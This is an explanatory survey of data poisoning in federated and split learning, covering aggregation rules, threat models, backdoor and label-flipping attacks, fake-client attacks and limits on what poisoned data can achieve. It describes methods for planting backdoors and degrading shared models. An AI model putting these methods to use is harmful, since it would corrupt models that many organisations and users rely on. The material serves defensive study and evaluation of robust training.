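# Poisoned client data in federated and split learning with honest servers: what the attacker can do and which defences fit

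## How do federated and split learning work, and where could an attacker interfere?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for mobile phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard phone keyboard among its early uses, and reinsurance, drug discovery and medical imaging among the fields where organisations had proposed it. Split learning has the same purpose but divides the model, with the data owner running the first few layers and a server running the rest.

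In both methods the raw data never reaches the server, so the people running the training cannot check it for mistakes or sabotage. Someone who can change a participant's examples can therefore change what the shared model learns, an attack called data poisoning. The extent of the effect depends on the steps between a training example and the finished model.

### One round of federated averaging

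A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

In federated learning a client is a device or organisation that holds training data, and the server is the machine that coordinates them. Avent and colleagues describe a typical round in five steps:

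1. The server picks some clients from those available. A phone may count as available only when it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. Those clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and obtains an update, the change from the parameters it received.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, dropping clients that respond too slowly.
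5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, fills in the arithmetic. Write $w_t$ for the parameters at the start of round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ for the total over the participating clients. Client $k$ splits its data into batches and for each batch $b$ takes the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number, the learning rate. With 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes over the data, that makes 300 steps before the server hears anything. If $u_k$ is the client's total change, the new model is

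$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k .$$

Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 1.00, and three clients take part.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Parameter after local training | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 1.50 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 1.20 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.05, so the parameter moves to 1.05. If A had sent +50 instead of +0.50, the parameter would have moved to 6.00, although A holds only a tenth of the data. Altered software can send +50 directly, but there may be no dataset that would lead the proper software to compute such a number. Adding data can also increase A's influence, because the weights follow the example counts. With 900 extra examples, A's weight would rise from 0.10 to 0.53.

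The table also shows why "the attacker controls a third" is ambiguous. An attacker who controls client C has a third of the clients but 60% of the examples, and "the compromised fraction" can mean either.

Averaging separately trained networks works only because all clients start the round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Averaging the networks produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

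### Split learning

Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, divided a network at one layer, the cut layer. Call the client's part $f_c$ and the server's part $f_s$. In the simplest, "vanilla" form, one training step runs as follows:

1. The client feeds a batch of examples $x$ through its layers and obtains $z = f_c(x)$, the cut-layer activations, or smashed data.
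2. It sends $z$ to the server, together with the correct labels $y$.
3. The server computes the prediction $\hat y = f_s(z)$, compares it with $y$, works backwards through its own layers and adjusts them.
4. It returns the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, and only that.
5. The client continues the backward pass through its layers and adjusts them too.

In the smallest possible case, the client and the server each do one multiplication. The client computes $z = ax$ with $a = 0.5$, the server computes $\hat y = bz$ with $b = 3$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$. For an input $x = 2$, the smashed value $z$ is 1 and the prediction is 3. If the label is 1, the prediction is too high by 2. The gradient for $b$ is then 2, the server returns a gradient of 6 for $z$, and the client computes a gradient of 12 for $a$. With a learning rate of 0.01, $b$ falls to 2.98 and $a$ to 0.38.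 If an attacker changes only the label, from 1 to 5, the smashed value stays the same but all the gradients change sign, so both parameters rise by the amount they would have fallen.

Splitting a network does not change the mathematics of training, because working backwards through the two halves in turn is the same as working backwards through the whole. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Gupta and Raskar reached 92.43% accuracy with the split network and 92.45% on a single machine. The advantage of splitting is that each client does less computation. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.15 teraflops per client on the same benchmark with 100 clients, against 29.4 for federated learning.

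In the original scheme, clients take turns training, and each one first fetches the client-side parameters from the client that trained last. The parameters are not averaged, so any effect one client's data had on the model passes directly to the next client.

Variants of split learning differ in whether the server sees the labels. In the vanilla form, the client sends its labels to the server. Vepakomma and colleagues also describe a U-shaped form for sensitive labels such as diagnoses, in which the client keeps the first and last layers and computes the loss itself, while the server runs only the middle layers. In *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020), the clients run the first four layers of an image network called DenseNet, and in the U-shaped version they also run its last layer. A further variant serves institutions that hold different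 records on the same people, such as scans at one and pathology results at another. Each institution computes its own smashed data, and the server joins the pieces before continuing. Corrupted labels at a hospital enter training in both the vanilla and U-shaped forms, but in the U-shaped form the server cannot check the labels because it never sees them.

*SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) combines federated and split learning so that clients don't have to wait for one another. All clients compute their smashed data in parallel and send it to a main server, which runs the later layers and returns gradients. A separate "fed server" then averages the clients' parts of the model, as in federated averaging, and sends the result back to every client.

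SplitFed has two versions. In version 1, the main server processes each client's smashed data separately and averages the resulting changes to the server-side layers. In version 2, it keeps one copy of those layers and updates it after processing each client's data, taking the clients in random order. A rule for combining updates can therefore screen updates to both halves of the model in version 1, but only those to the client-side half in version 2.

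### Phones and institutions

Cross-device training, one of two broad kinds of federated learning, runs on phones and similar devices. In the typical ranges given by Avent and colleagues, the server picks 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of one million to ten billion, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given device will probably take part only once, and at least 5% of those picked are likely to drop out during the round.

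Cross-silo training joins organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between two and a hundred of them. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) also puts the usual number within a hundred. These clients are almost always available, and most take part in every round. Most research has concerned phones instead. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) set out to address this imbalance by interviewing practitioners.

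An attacker has a much better chance against a federation of ten hospitals than against one of a million phones. One compromised hospital is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. To control even 1% of the phones, the attacker must compromise 10,000 of them, and if the server picks 100 phones at random per round, about 37% of rounds will include none of the compromised phones.

### Heterogeneity

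Honest clients do not hold the same kind of data, and so they do not send the same updates. Avent and colleagues separate several forms of this heterogeneity:

- The inputs differ: people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths.
- The labels occur in different proportions: photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos.
- The same label covers different-looking inputs: parked cars are under snow in some places and not in others.
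- The same input gets different labels: two users may disagree on whether a sentence is friendly.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

Experiments usually imitate only the uneven label proportions, by dividing a standard dataset unequally among clients. In a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, drew each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to produce random shares. They set its parameter $\alpha$ to 0.5; smaller values make the shares more uneven. More extreme set-ups give each client only two labels. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, report that skewed labels or inputs, and very small local datasets, make the clients' updates point in different directions.

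Heterogeneity also makes an attack harder to detect. If an attacker swaps a client's labels, that client has the same inputs as other clients but different labels, which is also one of the honest forms of heterogeneity listed. A server that sees only updates has to tell the two cases apart by the updates' size and direction.

### What an attacker may want

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy overall. A targeted attack aims to cause particular mistakes, such as reading one kind of road sign as another, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. A backdoor is a targeted attack whose effect appears only on inputs with a property the attacker chose.

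In Avent and colleagues' example of a backdoor, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model associates the mark with birds, so the attacker can later add it to another picture of a green car to have it misclassified. A "semantic" backdoor is instead triggered by a property the picture already has. For example, the model classifies all green cars as birds, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the picture when the model is used.

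Test accuracy reveals an untargeted attack but can look normal when the model has a backdoor, so experimenters also report the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. These categories of attack can overlap. For example, an attack on a feature that occurs in every test input is in effect untargeted.

### How the server combines updates

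The server combines updates using a formula called an aggregation rule. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a single faulty machine can skew a plain average arbitrarily. In computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything at all. A robust aggregator is an aggregation rule designed to limit the influence of a minority of Byzantine participants.

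This example has five equally weighted clients and, again, one parameter. Four honest clients send updates of −0.1, +0.1, +0.2 and +0.6, which average +0.20, and the fifth client, an attacker, sends +50. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of clients and $u_i$ is the update from client $i$.

| Rule | Combined update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_i u_i$ | 10.16 |
| Norm bounding, $M=1$ | $\frac1n\sum_i \dfrac{u_i}{\max(1,\lVert u_i\rVert/M)}$ | 0.36 |
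| Coordinate-wise median | $\mathrm{median}(u_{1,j},\dots,u_{n,j})$ for each parameter $j$ | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.2$ | $\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{i\in U_j}u_{i,j}$ for each parameter $j$ | 0.30 |
| Multi-Krum, $f=1$, $m=4$ | $\frac1m\sum_{i\in S}u_i$ | 0.20 |

Norm bounding, which Zhang and colleagues call norm clipping, shrinks any update longer than $M$ to length $M$ without changing its direction. The median and the trimmed mean, as Yin and colleagues define them, treat each parameter separately. For the trimmed mean, $U_j$ contains the values left after the server discards the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$.

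Multi-Krum scores whole updates. It extends Krum, the rule from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), and requires a guess $f$ at the number of attackers. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. The server averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, the set $S$; Krum is the case $m=1$. In the example, the attacker's score is about 4,920 and no honest client's exceeds 0.41. With $m=3$, however, the rule would also exclude the honest client that sent +0.6, whose data is unusual, and the result would drop to 0.07.

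*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains a proof of resilience for a version of Multi-Krum that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any minority of attackers. For the same version, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, bound how much the error can grow with heterogeneity. They define a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average to the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. With ten clients and two attackers, this minimum is one third, and their bounds for Multi-Krum with $m=8$ put its coefficient between 1.33 and 4.43. The same coefficient allows only a small error when honest clients are similar, because the variance is small, but a large one when they differ widely. The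 worst case is taken over all possible vectors, including many that no training run on real data might produce.

### Six points of interference

A training example starts as raw data, such as a photograph, a sensor reading or a typed sentence. Anyone who can edit or add to these records can interfere at this stage, for instance by stamping a mark on some of the pictures. An attacker can also interfere at the next stage, labelling, by replacing correct labels with wrong ones. This is called label flipping, and it can follow a fixed rule. In one version that Zhang and colleagues describe, label $l$ out of $L$ becomes $L-l-1$, so among the ten digits 0 becomes 9 and 3 becomes 6. A data-only attacker can interfere only with raw data and labels, because they can change clients' training data but not their software, their messages or the servers.

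An attacker who controls the training code, which turns data into an update, can change the learning rate, the number of passes or the loss, for example by adding a term that keeps the poisoned update close to ordinary ones. In split learning, the client then sends activations, called smashed data, to the server, and a client with altered software can send activations that correspond to no input. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) note in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* that split learning has no robust way to verify that training ran as it should.

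The update is the last thing to leave the client. An attacker who can forge it may reverse its sign, replace it with random noise, or multiply it until it outweighs everyone else's. Tampering with the update or with the code that computes it is called model poisoning. Poisoned data also changes the update, but only through the unmodified training program. Avent and colleagues conclude that any defence against arbitrary updates can also be used against poisoned data. They add that the Byzantine assumption of arbitrary updates may be too strong for poisoned data, and that an aggregation rule designed only for poisoned data might do better.

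The final point is the server, where an attacker could rewrite the shared model directly and would have no need of clients.

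## What exactly can a data-only attacker do, and who could be one?

A poisoned client differs from an honest one only in its dataset. Let $D_i$ be the data that client $i$ would honestly hold, and let $T(w_t, D_i)$ be the update that the prescribed training program computes from those data and the current parameters $w_t$. An honest client sends $T(w_t, D_i)$. A poisoned client sends

$$u_i' = T(w_t, D_i'), \qquad D_i' \in \mathcal{D}_i,$$

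where $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains every dataset that the attacker is able to supply for that client. An update of this form is an attainable update. A forged update need not have this form.

In split learning, the attacker chooses an input $x'$ and a label. The poisoned client runs $x'$ through its layers and sends the true output, $f_c(x')$, with that label. The attacker can change this output, called the smashed data, only by changing the input.

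### What the definition allows and forbids

The attacker can relabel examples, alter inputs, and add, copy or delete examples. They can prepare the poisoned data with any software, because this happens outside the training program. Nguyen and colleagues list several attacks that use generative networks to craft harmful examples from a small amount of data. In *Federated learning under attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues tested one such attack, VagueGAN, along with flipped labels and altered input features, on one of ten clients.

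Poisoned clients may also work together. Avent and colleagues distinguish collusion within a round from collusion across rounds, in which past participants help future ones plan their attacks.

Extra examples give a client more weight in the average and also lengthen its local training. Ten times the examples means ten times the steps. The attacker gets these steps without changing the number of passes, which the server sets. The examples must exist, because a data-only attacker cannot make a client send a false message, such as reporting 6,000 examples when it holds 600.

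Under the definition, the attacker also cannot change the learning rate, the number of passes or the loss, edit smashed data, or multiply an update before the client sends it. An attack can depend heavily on multiplication, as *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) showed. The researchers controlled one of ten clients and tried to make the shared model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. They multiplied the malicious update by ten to cancel the division by ten in the average, and after three rounds the model made the mistake with high confidence. When they instead put 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture into the client's data and multiplied nothing, the attack failed completely. Nguyen and colleagues also report in their 2026 review that averaging can dilute mislabelled data.

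### What an honest server guarantees

An honest server follows the protocol for selecting clients, sending them the current parameters and combining their updates. In split learning, it also computes the later layers and their gradients correctly. SplitFed has two servers, the fed server and the main server, and both must be honest. In *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, Ismail and Shukla (2023) assume that the main server is honest and that malicious clients can manipulate only their own training data and cannot influence the fed server's averaging.

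An honest server follows the protocol, so if the protocol prescribes a plain average, the server averages the poisoned updates in with the rest. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared 14 federated learning platforms and found a robust aggregator on only three.

An attacker can also tamper with client software when the server is honest. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) assumes an honest server but lets the attacker edit weights and gradients on 20% of the clients. Its results therefore apply to a much stronger attacker than Ismail and Shukla's, although both papers study poisoning in SplitFed.

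*Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) explains that an honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, party follows the protocol but tries to learn other people's private data from the messages it receives. Curiosity alone does not affect the trained model, because a curious server sends the same messages as any other honest server. It does affect which defences are available, because organisers who worry about a curious server may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones, where secure aggregation protects updates from an honest-but-curious attacker who can read the server's memory.

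Suppose again that five clients send −0.1, +0.1, +0.2, +0.6 and +50. Under secure aggregation the server learns only the total, 50.8. It can compute the mean, but it cannot compute the median or find out which client sent the 50.

### Attacks that go by the wrong name

Researchers use "data poisoning" loosely. Zhang and colleagues class five well-known attacks as hybrid because the attacks combine poisoned data with altered training or updates, but they discuss this class alongside data poisoning because the goals are similar. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) lists an "inverted-loss" attack as data poisoning, although the attack replaces the loss function and leaves the data unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues discuss an inverted-gradient attack under data poisoning, while *Federated Behavioural Planes* classes inverted gradients as model poisoning.

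In the table below, a trigger is the mark or pattern that activates a backdoor.

| Attack | Change to the data | Change beyond the data | Data-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Wrong labels | None | Yes |
| BadNets | Trigger added to images, which get the attacker's label | None | Yes |
| Distributed backdoor attack | Each client's data carry one piece of the trigger | Multiplies the updates | No |
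| Model replacement | Backdoor examples | Adds a loss term that keeps the update looking ordinary, then multiplies it | No |
| Edge-case backdoor | Rare, unusual inputs | Keeps the update within a length limit; one version also multiplies it | No |
| Neurotoxin | Backdoor examples | Confines the update to parameters that honest clients rarely change | No |
| Alternating minimisation | Chosen inputs with wrong labels | Trains in turn for the attack and for disguise, and multiplies the malicious part | No |
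| Inverted loss | None | Replaces the loss | No |
| Inverted gradient | None | Reverses the direction of training | No |

Several of these attacks would become data-only if the attacker kept the poisoned examples and dropped the rest, but test results for the full attacks do not carry over to the data-only versions. For example, norm bounding can weaken the distributed backdoor attack by undoing the scaling-up of the attacker's updates, but this does not show whether it works against the same triggers in unscaled updates.

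### Four grades of access to data

How much harm a data-only attacker can do depends on which datasets $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains.

An attacker who can change only labels turns each example $(x_j, y_j)$ into $(x_j, y_j')$. A contractor who labels a hospital's scans but cannot edit them could do this. Ismail and Shukla's attacks all change only labels. One relabels every example of a chosen class as another chosen class, and another assigns labels at random. A third replaces the label of an input in the chosen class with the label of the input farthest from it.

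Someone who controls both inputs and labels can supply any examples. This is the strongest grade because it includes everything the others allow. A phone's owner has this control over the data the phone contributes to a keyboard model, because the typed text provides both the input (the words so far) and the label (the next word).

In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct and the attacker makes small changes to the inputs, so that $(x_j, y_j)$ becomes $(x_j + \delta_j, y_j)$ with $\lVert\delta_j\rVert$ below some limit. An outsider could do this by publishing pictures that an honest client later collects and labels correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues exclude clean-label attacks from their study of federated learning. They argue that nobody inspects the clients' data, so the attacker need not hide, and that such attacks require the shared model's parameters during training, which a federated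 attacker lacks. The first argument holds when the attacker owns the client, but an honest hospital may well check its own records. The second is hard to reconcile with the protocol, in which the server sends the parameters to every selected client, and Bhagoji and colleagues' own attacker starts from them. *Clean label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* describes an attack that uses the model. The attacker chooses small perturbations by comparing the gradient of the attacker's loss with that of normal training, and waits until the model has almost converged. The attack succeeds with high probability when 1% of the data is poisoned.

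People who control only a few records inside an honest organisation, such as patients of a hospital or customers of a bank, have the narrowest access. In this case, $D_i'$ differs from $D_i$ in at most $k$ records. Suppose ten hospitals hold 50,000 records each and an attacker has altered 50 at one of them. The compromised fraction is then 10% of clients but 0.01% of records. A rule that rejects that hospital's whole update also discards the contribution of its 49,950 unaltered records.

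### Eight combinations, two of them "practical"

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, asked which attackers a production system is likely to face. They describe an attacker by three dimensions:

- **Objective.** An attacker may want to disrupt the service for its users or to slip particular inputs past it, may target all inputs or a chosen set, and may or may not care which wrong answer the model gives.
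- **Knowledge.** A "whitebox" attacker can read the shared model's parameters and see its predictions, and a "nobox" attacker can do neither. An attacker may also know the data of all clients or only of the compromised ones.
- **Capability.** This covers both access and frequency. The attacker either breaks into the device and manipulates updates, or changes only the local data. An offline attacker poisons the clients once, before training, and an online attacker does so repeatedly and adaptively.

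They concentrate on untargeted attacks, partly because these can go unnoticed. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it would have reached 85% without the attack. They also assume attackers know only the compromised clients' data. This leaves eight combinations, with two options each for the attacker's access, knowledge of the model and frequency of attack.

| Attacker changes | Sees the model | Frequency | Verdict of Shejwalkar and colleagues |
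|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No | Offline | Invalid: anyone who can alter updates can read the model |
| Updates | No | Online | Invalid, for the same reason |
| Updates | Yes | Offline | Unreasonable: an online attack would be stronger |
| Updates | Yes | Online | Practical |
| Data | No | Offline | Practical |
| Data | No | Online | Impractical: the attacker has no current model to adapt to |
| Data | Yes | Offline | Unreasonable: the attacker could forge updates instead |
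| Data | Yes | Online | Unreasonable, for the same reason |

The paper numbers the two practical combinations in opposite orders in its text and summary table, so it is safer to describe them in words than to cite them by number.

### Does a data-only attacker see the model?

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an attacker who only poisons data has no access to the model. On phones, they argue, the model an app uses for predictions is separate from the one in training, so querying the app reveals nothing about the latter. The server sends the training model only to the few clients it selects in each round. To read it, an attacker must break into a device, and to read it in most rounds they must break into a great many. Anyone who has done that can forge updates, which is more effective than poisoning data. An attacker who only poisons data has therefore presumably not seen the model and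 cannot adapt the poisoned data to it.

This argument concerns what attackers would choose to do, and it is much weaker for institutions than for phones. Avent and colleagues say that a complete lack of model access is "generally *not* the case in federated learning", because the server broadcasts the model for local training. In cross-silo training, the same clients take part in every round. A hospital employee might be allowed to inspect each new model and edit records, but be unable to alter the training program without colleagues noticing. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves consider forged updates unlikely among banks and hospitals, which are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software. In that setting, an insider who sees the model still has a reason to poison data, and can revise the poisoned data as training proceeds.

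The argument is stronger for phones but not conclusive. Suppose the attacker controls 0.1% of a large population and the server picks 100 phones per round. At least one compromised phone then takes part in $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%, of rounds. An attacker who could read those phones' memory would get a fresh copy of the model roughly every tenth round. Avent and colleagues call this "stale whitebox" access. Cao and Gong (2022) observe in *MPAF* that the shared model's updates change little from one round to the next, especially near convergence, so old copies can be useful. Such an attacker might still be unable to forge updates if the server accepted updates only from unmodified software.

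The offline label also combines how often an attacker poisons the data with whether the attacker adapts. Shejwalkar and colleagues define an online attack as both repeated and adaptive, but a person who types misleading text every day poisons a keyboard model repeatedly without knowing anything about the model. That person may have to keep typing it, because a single batch of poison would expire if the app deleted old training examples after a set period, as Bonawitz and colleagues recommend.

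If the poisoned examples stay on the client, a one-time attack can produce new harmful updates throughout training. Each time the server selects the client, the program computes an update that fits the current parameters to the wrong labels. The attacker does not have to know the parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues' remark that the impact of an offline attack may quickly fade applies best to a client that the server selects early and never again.

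Later researchers have given their attackers more knowledge. The attacker in *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) controls one client, sees each model the server broadcasts to it, and poisons its own stream of data over time. This attacker also controls local training, so it is not purely data-only, but one that only read the broadcast model and poisoned its stream would still fit the definition. The offline attacker with no model access fairly represents a stranger who feeds bad data to phones, so an experiment with fixed label flips is a weak test of a system that insiders could attack.

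### How many clients could an attacker reach?

Earlier papers on untargeted attacks and defences often assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so buying that many would cost about $6.25 billion. They also find other routes expensive, such as renting a large botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or compromising a popular app. The attacker would have to avoid malware scanners and might need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with each new version of the app. A team with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer who could reach a tenth of all clients could probably take over the server as well.

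"Back to the Drawing Board: A Critical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Production Federated ..." concludes that an attacker can realistically forge updates on at most 0.01% of clients. It allows 0.1% for data poisoning, because the attacker does not need access to the device's internals. Within these ranges, it reports only small losses of accuracy from data poisoning. The limits are informed judgements about large phone systems, since they come from surveys and discussions with experts and two of the paper's authors worked at Google Research, but they are not derived from a count of actual attacks.

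The percentages are less meaningful in small populations. Shejwalkar and colleagues' range for cross-device training begins at about a thousand clients, where 0.1% is a single phone. Bonawitz and colleagues' system also had to handle populations of a few dozen devices during development. With ten hospitals, a single hospital with poisoned data is 10% of the clients.

Chen and colleagues accept much of the criticism of earlier work but consider it practical for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients, which is ten to a hundred times the limit for data poisoning in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Their simulations use 100 clients, so the smallest share they can test is 1%, a single client. They insist that the server pick clients at random, since many attacks assume that a fixed number of malicious clients take part in every round. By their calculation, if the server picks 10 of 100 clients,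 an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance that at least four of those picked are malicious.

The size of the poisoned dataset matters as well. Shejwalkar and colleagues let a compromised client hold up to 100 times the average amount of data. Beyond that, they argue, a phone could not finish training within the round, and an institution would notice and remove the excess. This is a generous allowance if the server weights clients by their number of examples. When 0.1% of clients hold 100 times the average, their share of all examples is

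$$\frac{0.001 \times 100}{0.001 \times 100 + 0.999} \approx 9.1\%.$$

An attacker at the edge of the "practical" range would thus have about a tenth of the influence on a weighted average, unless the server limits how many examples each client may contribute.

### Fake accounts and genuine phones

The cost argument assumes that attackers must break into other people's devices. Cao and Gong replied that attackers can create their own clients. An Android emulator imitates a phone in software, and one computer can run many copies. In their attack, each fake client sends the update $\lambda(w' - w_t)$, where $w'$ is a deliberately bad model and $\lambda$ is a large multiplier. Adding 10% fake clients reduced accuracy on a dataset of shopping records by 32%, even though the server used a trimmed mean.

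Those clients forge their updates, so the damage they cause is weak evidence about data poisoning. But how an attacker gets clients doesn't determine what the clients do. An emulator that runs the genuine app on invented data is a poisoned client in the strict sense, and it costs almost nothing.

A service may not admit fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep out mass fake accounts, and argue that a provider who cannot do so should fix that before adopting federated learning. This is good advice, but providers who do not follow it remain exposed. Cao and Gong's experiments assume that the fake clients have already joined. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) assumes the same, and gives Google's next-word prediction as an example of a system that someone with a laptop could infiltrate. Google is a poor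 example, because Bonawitz and colleagues describe a check, called attestation, that is meant to admit only genuine devices and apps.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, reconcile the two positions by considering who runs the system. They expect attackers of well-protected applications, such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri, to compromise real devices, but fewer than 1% of them. They expect fake clients to exceed 10% when an application relies on third-party software or trains on the users of a social network with many fake accounts. They place networks of cameras and routers between these cases. An attacker there might hijack a few real devices, train a generative model on their data and use it to supply many fake clients with realistic examples. Their attacker then forges updates, but a data-only attacker could use the same generated data.

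Attestation does not stop people who use their own phones as the manufacturer intended. Bonawitz and colleagues mention "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model" as a possible concern that their design does not address. The phones and the app are genuine, and only the typed text is malicious. At $25 per phone, controlling 0.1% of a population of one million would take 1,000 phones and cost $25,000. The same share of a billion users would cost $25 million. A large group of ordinary users who agreed to type the same misleading phrases would not have to buy any phones.

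In cross-silo training, the most likely data-only attacker is an insider or a supplier, such as a clerk who can edit records, a labelling contractor, or a manager whose organisation would benefit from a worse shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect institutions to inspect their data and remove oversized poisoned sets. This depends on the inspector being honest, and a check on size would not catch an insider who alters existing records without adding new ones.

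## Can poisoned data do everything that a forged update can?

A client with poisoned data can send only the updates that correct training produces from that data, whereas a forged update can be any list of numbers. How much this limits the attacker depends on the kind of model. For some simple models, an attacker with enough data can lead training to the same result as one who forges updates. For neural networks, poisoned data has come close to the effect of forged updates only in some settings, where the attacker could read the model and change the data at every training step.

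### How hard one example can push

Many classifiers end in a softmax layer. It multiplies a vector of features $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, which gives one score per class, and converts the scores into probabilities $p$ that add up to 1. The usual loss for an example with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_W \ell = (p-e_y)\,x^\top,$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 at the label's position and 0 everywhere else. The length, or norm, of this gradient is $\lVert p-e_y\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$. If $q$ is the total probability that the model gives to the other classes, then

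$$\lVert p-e_y\rVert^2 = q^2+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2 \le 2q^2 \le 2 .$$

One example's gradient is therefore never longer than $\sqrt2\,\lVert x\rVert$, whatever its label.

Suppose there are three classes, $x$ has length 1, and the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The correct label is class 1.

| What the client sends | $p-e_y$ | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the correct label | (−0.10, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.13 |
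| Gradient for the label flipped to class 3 | (0.90, 0.07, −0.97) | 1.33 |
| Longest gradient that any label could give | – | 1.41 |
| Forgery: the flipped gradient times 1,000 | – | 1,325 |

Flipping an example's label makes it push the model about ten times as hard as it should. That is already 94% of the maximum for a single example, whereas an attacker who forges the update can multiply it by any amount.

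The bound depends on how large $x$ can be. An image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28. If the training program accepts pixel values up to a million, the attacker can make the bound a million times larger. In a deep network, $x$ is the output of the previous layer, and the $\sqrt2$ bound covers only the output layer, because the gradients for earlier layers contain further factors that depend on the weights.

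### Which gradients data can produce

If a client takes a single training step, its attainable updates follow directly from the gradients that its data can produce. For current parameters $w$ and a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of examples that the attacker may supply, these are

$$G(w)=\{\nabla_w \ell(w;z) : z\in\mathcal{Z}\},$$

or, in mathematical terms, the image of the allowed data under the gradient. A batch produces an average of members of this set.

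*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) draws these possibilities as nested regions. The outermost region contains every vector, and a forger can send any of them. The next contains the gradients of all conceivable inputs, and the one inside that contains only the gradients of valid inputs, such as images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a smaller region for an attacker who can change only labels. With fixed inputs and a fixed list of classes, that region contains a finite number of gradients.

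The regions can differ greatly in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while the main network in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments has 1.6 million parameters, so one image can produce only a small fraction of the possible gradients.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows that, for linear models, the type of loss also matters. In least-squares regression, the gradient of one example is $(w^\top x-y)\,x$. If inputs and labels have no limits, the attacker can produce any desired gradient $g$ by setting $x=g$ and $y=w^\top g-1$. Poisoned data can therefore do everything that a forged gradient can in this case.

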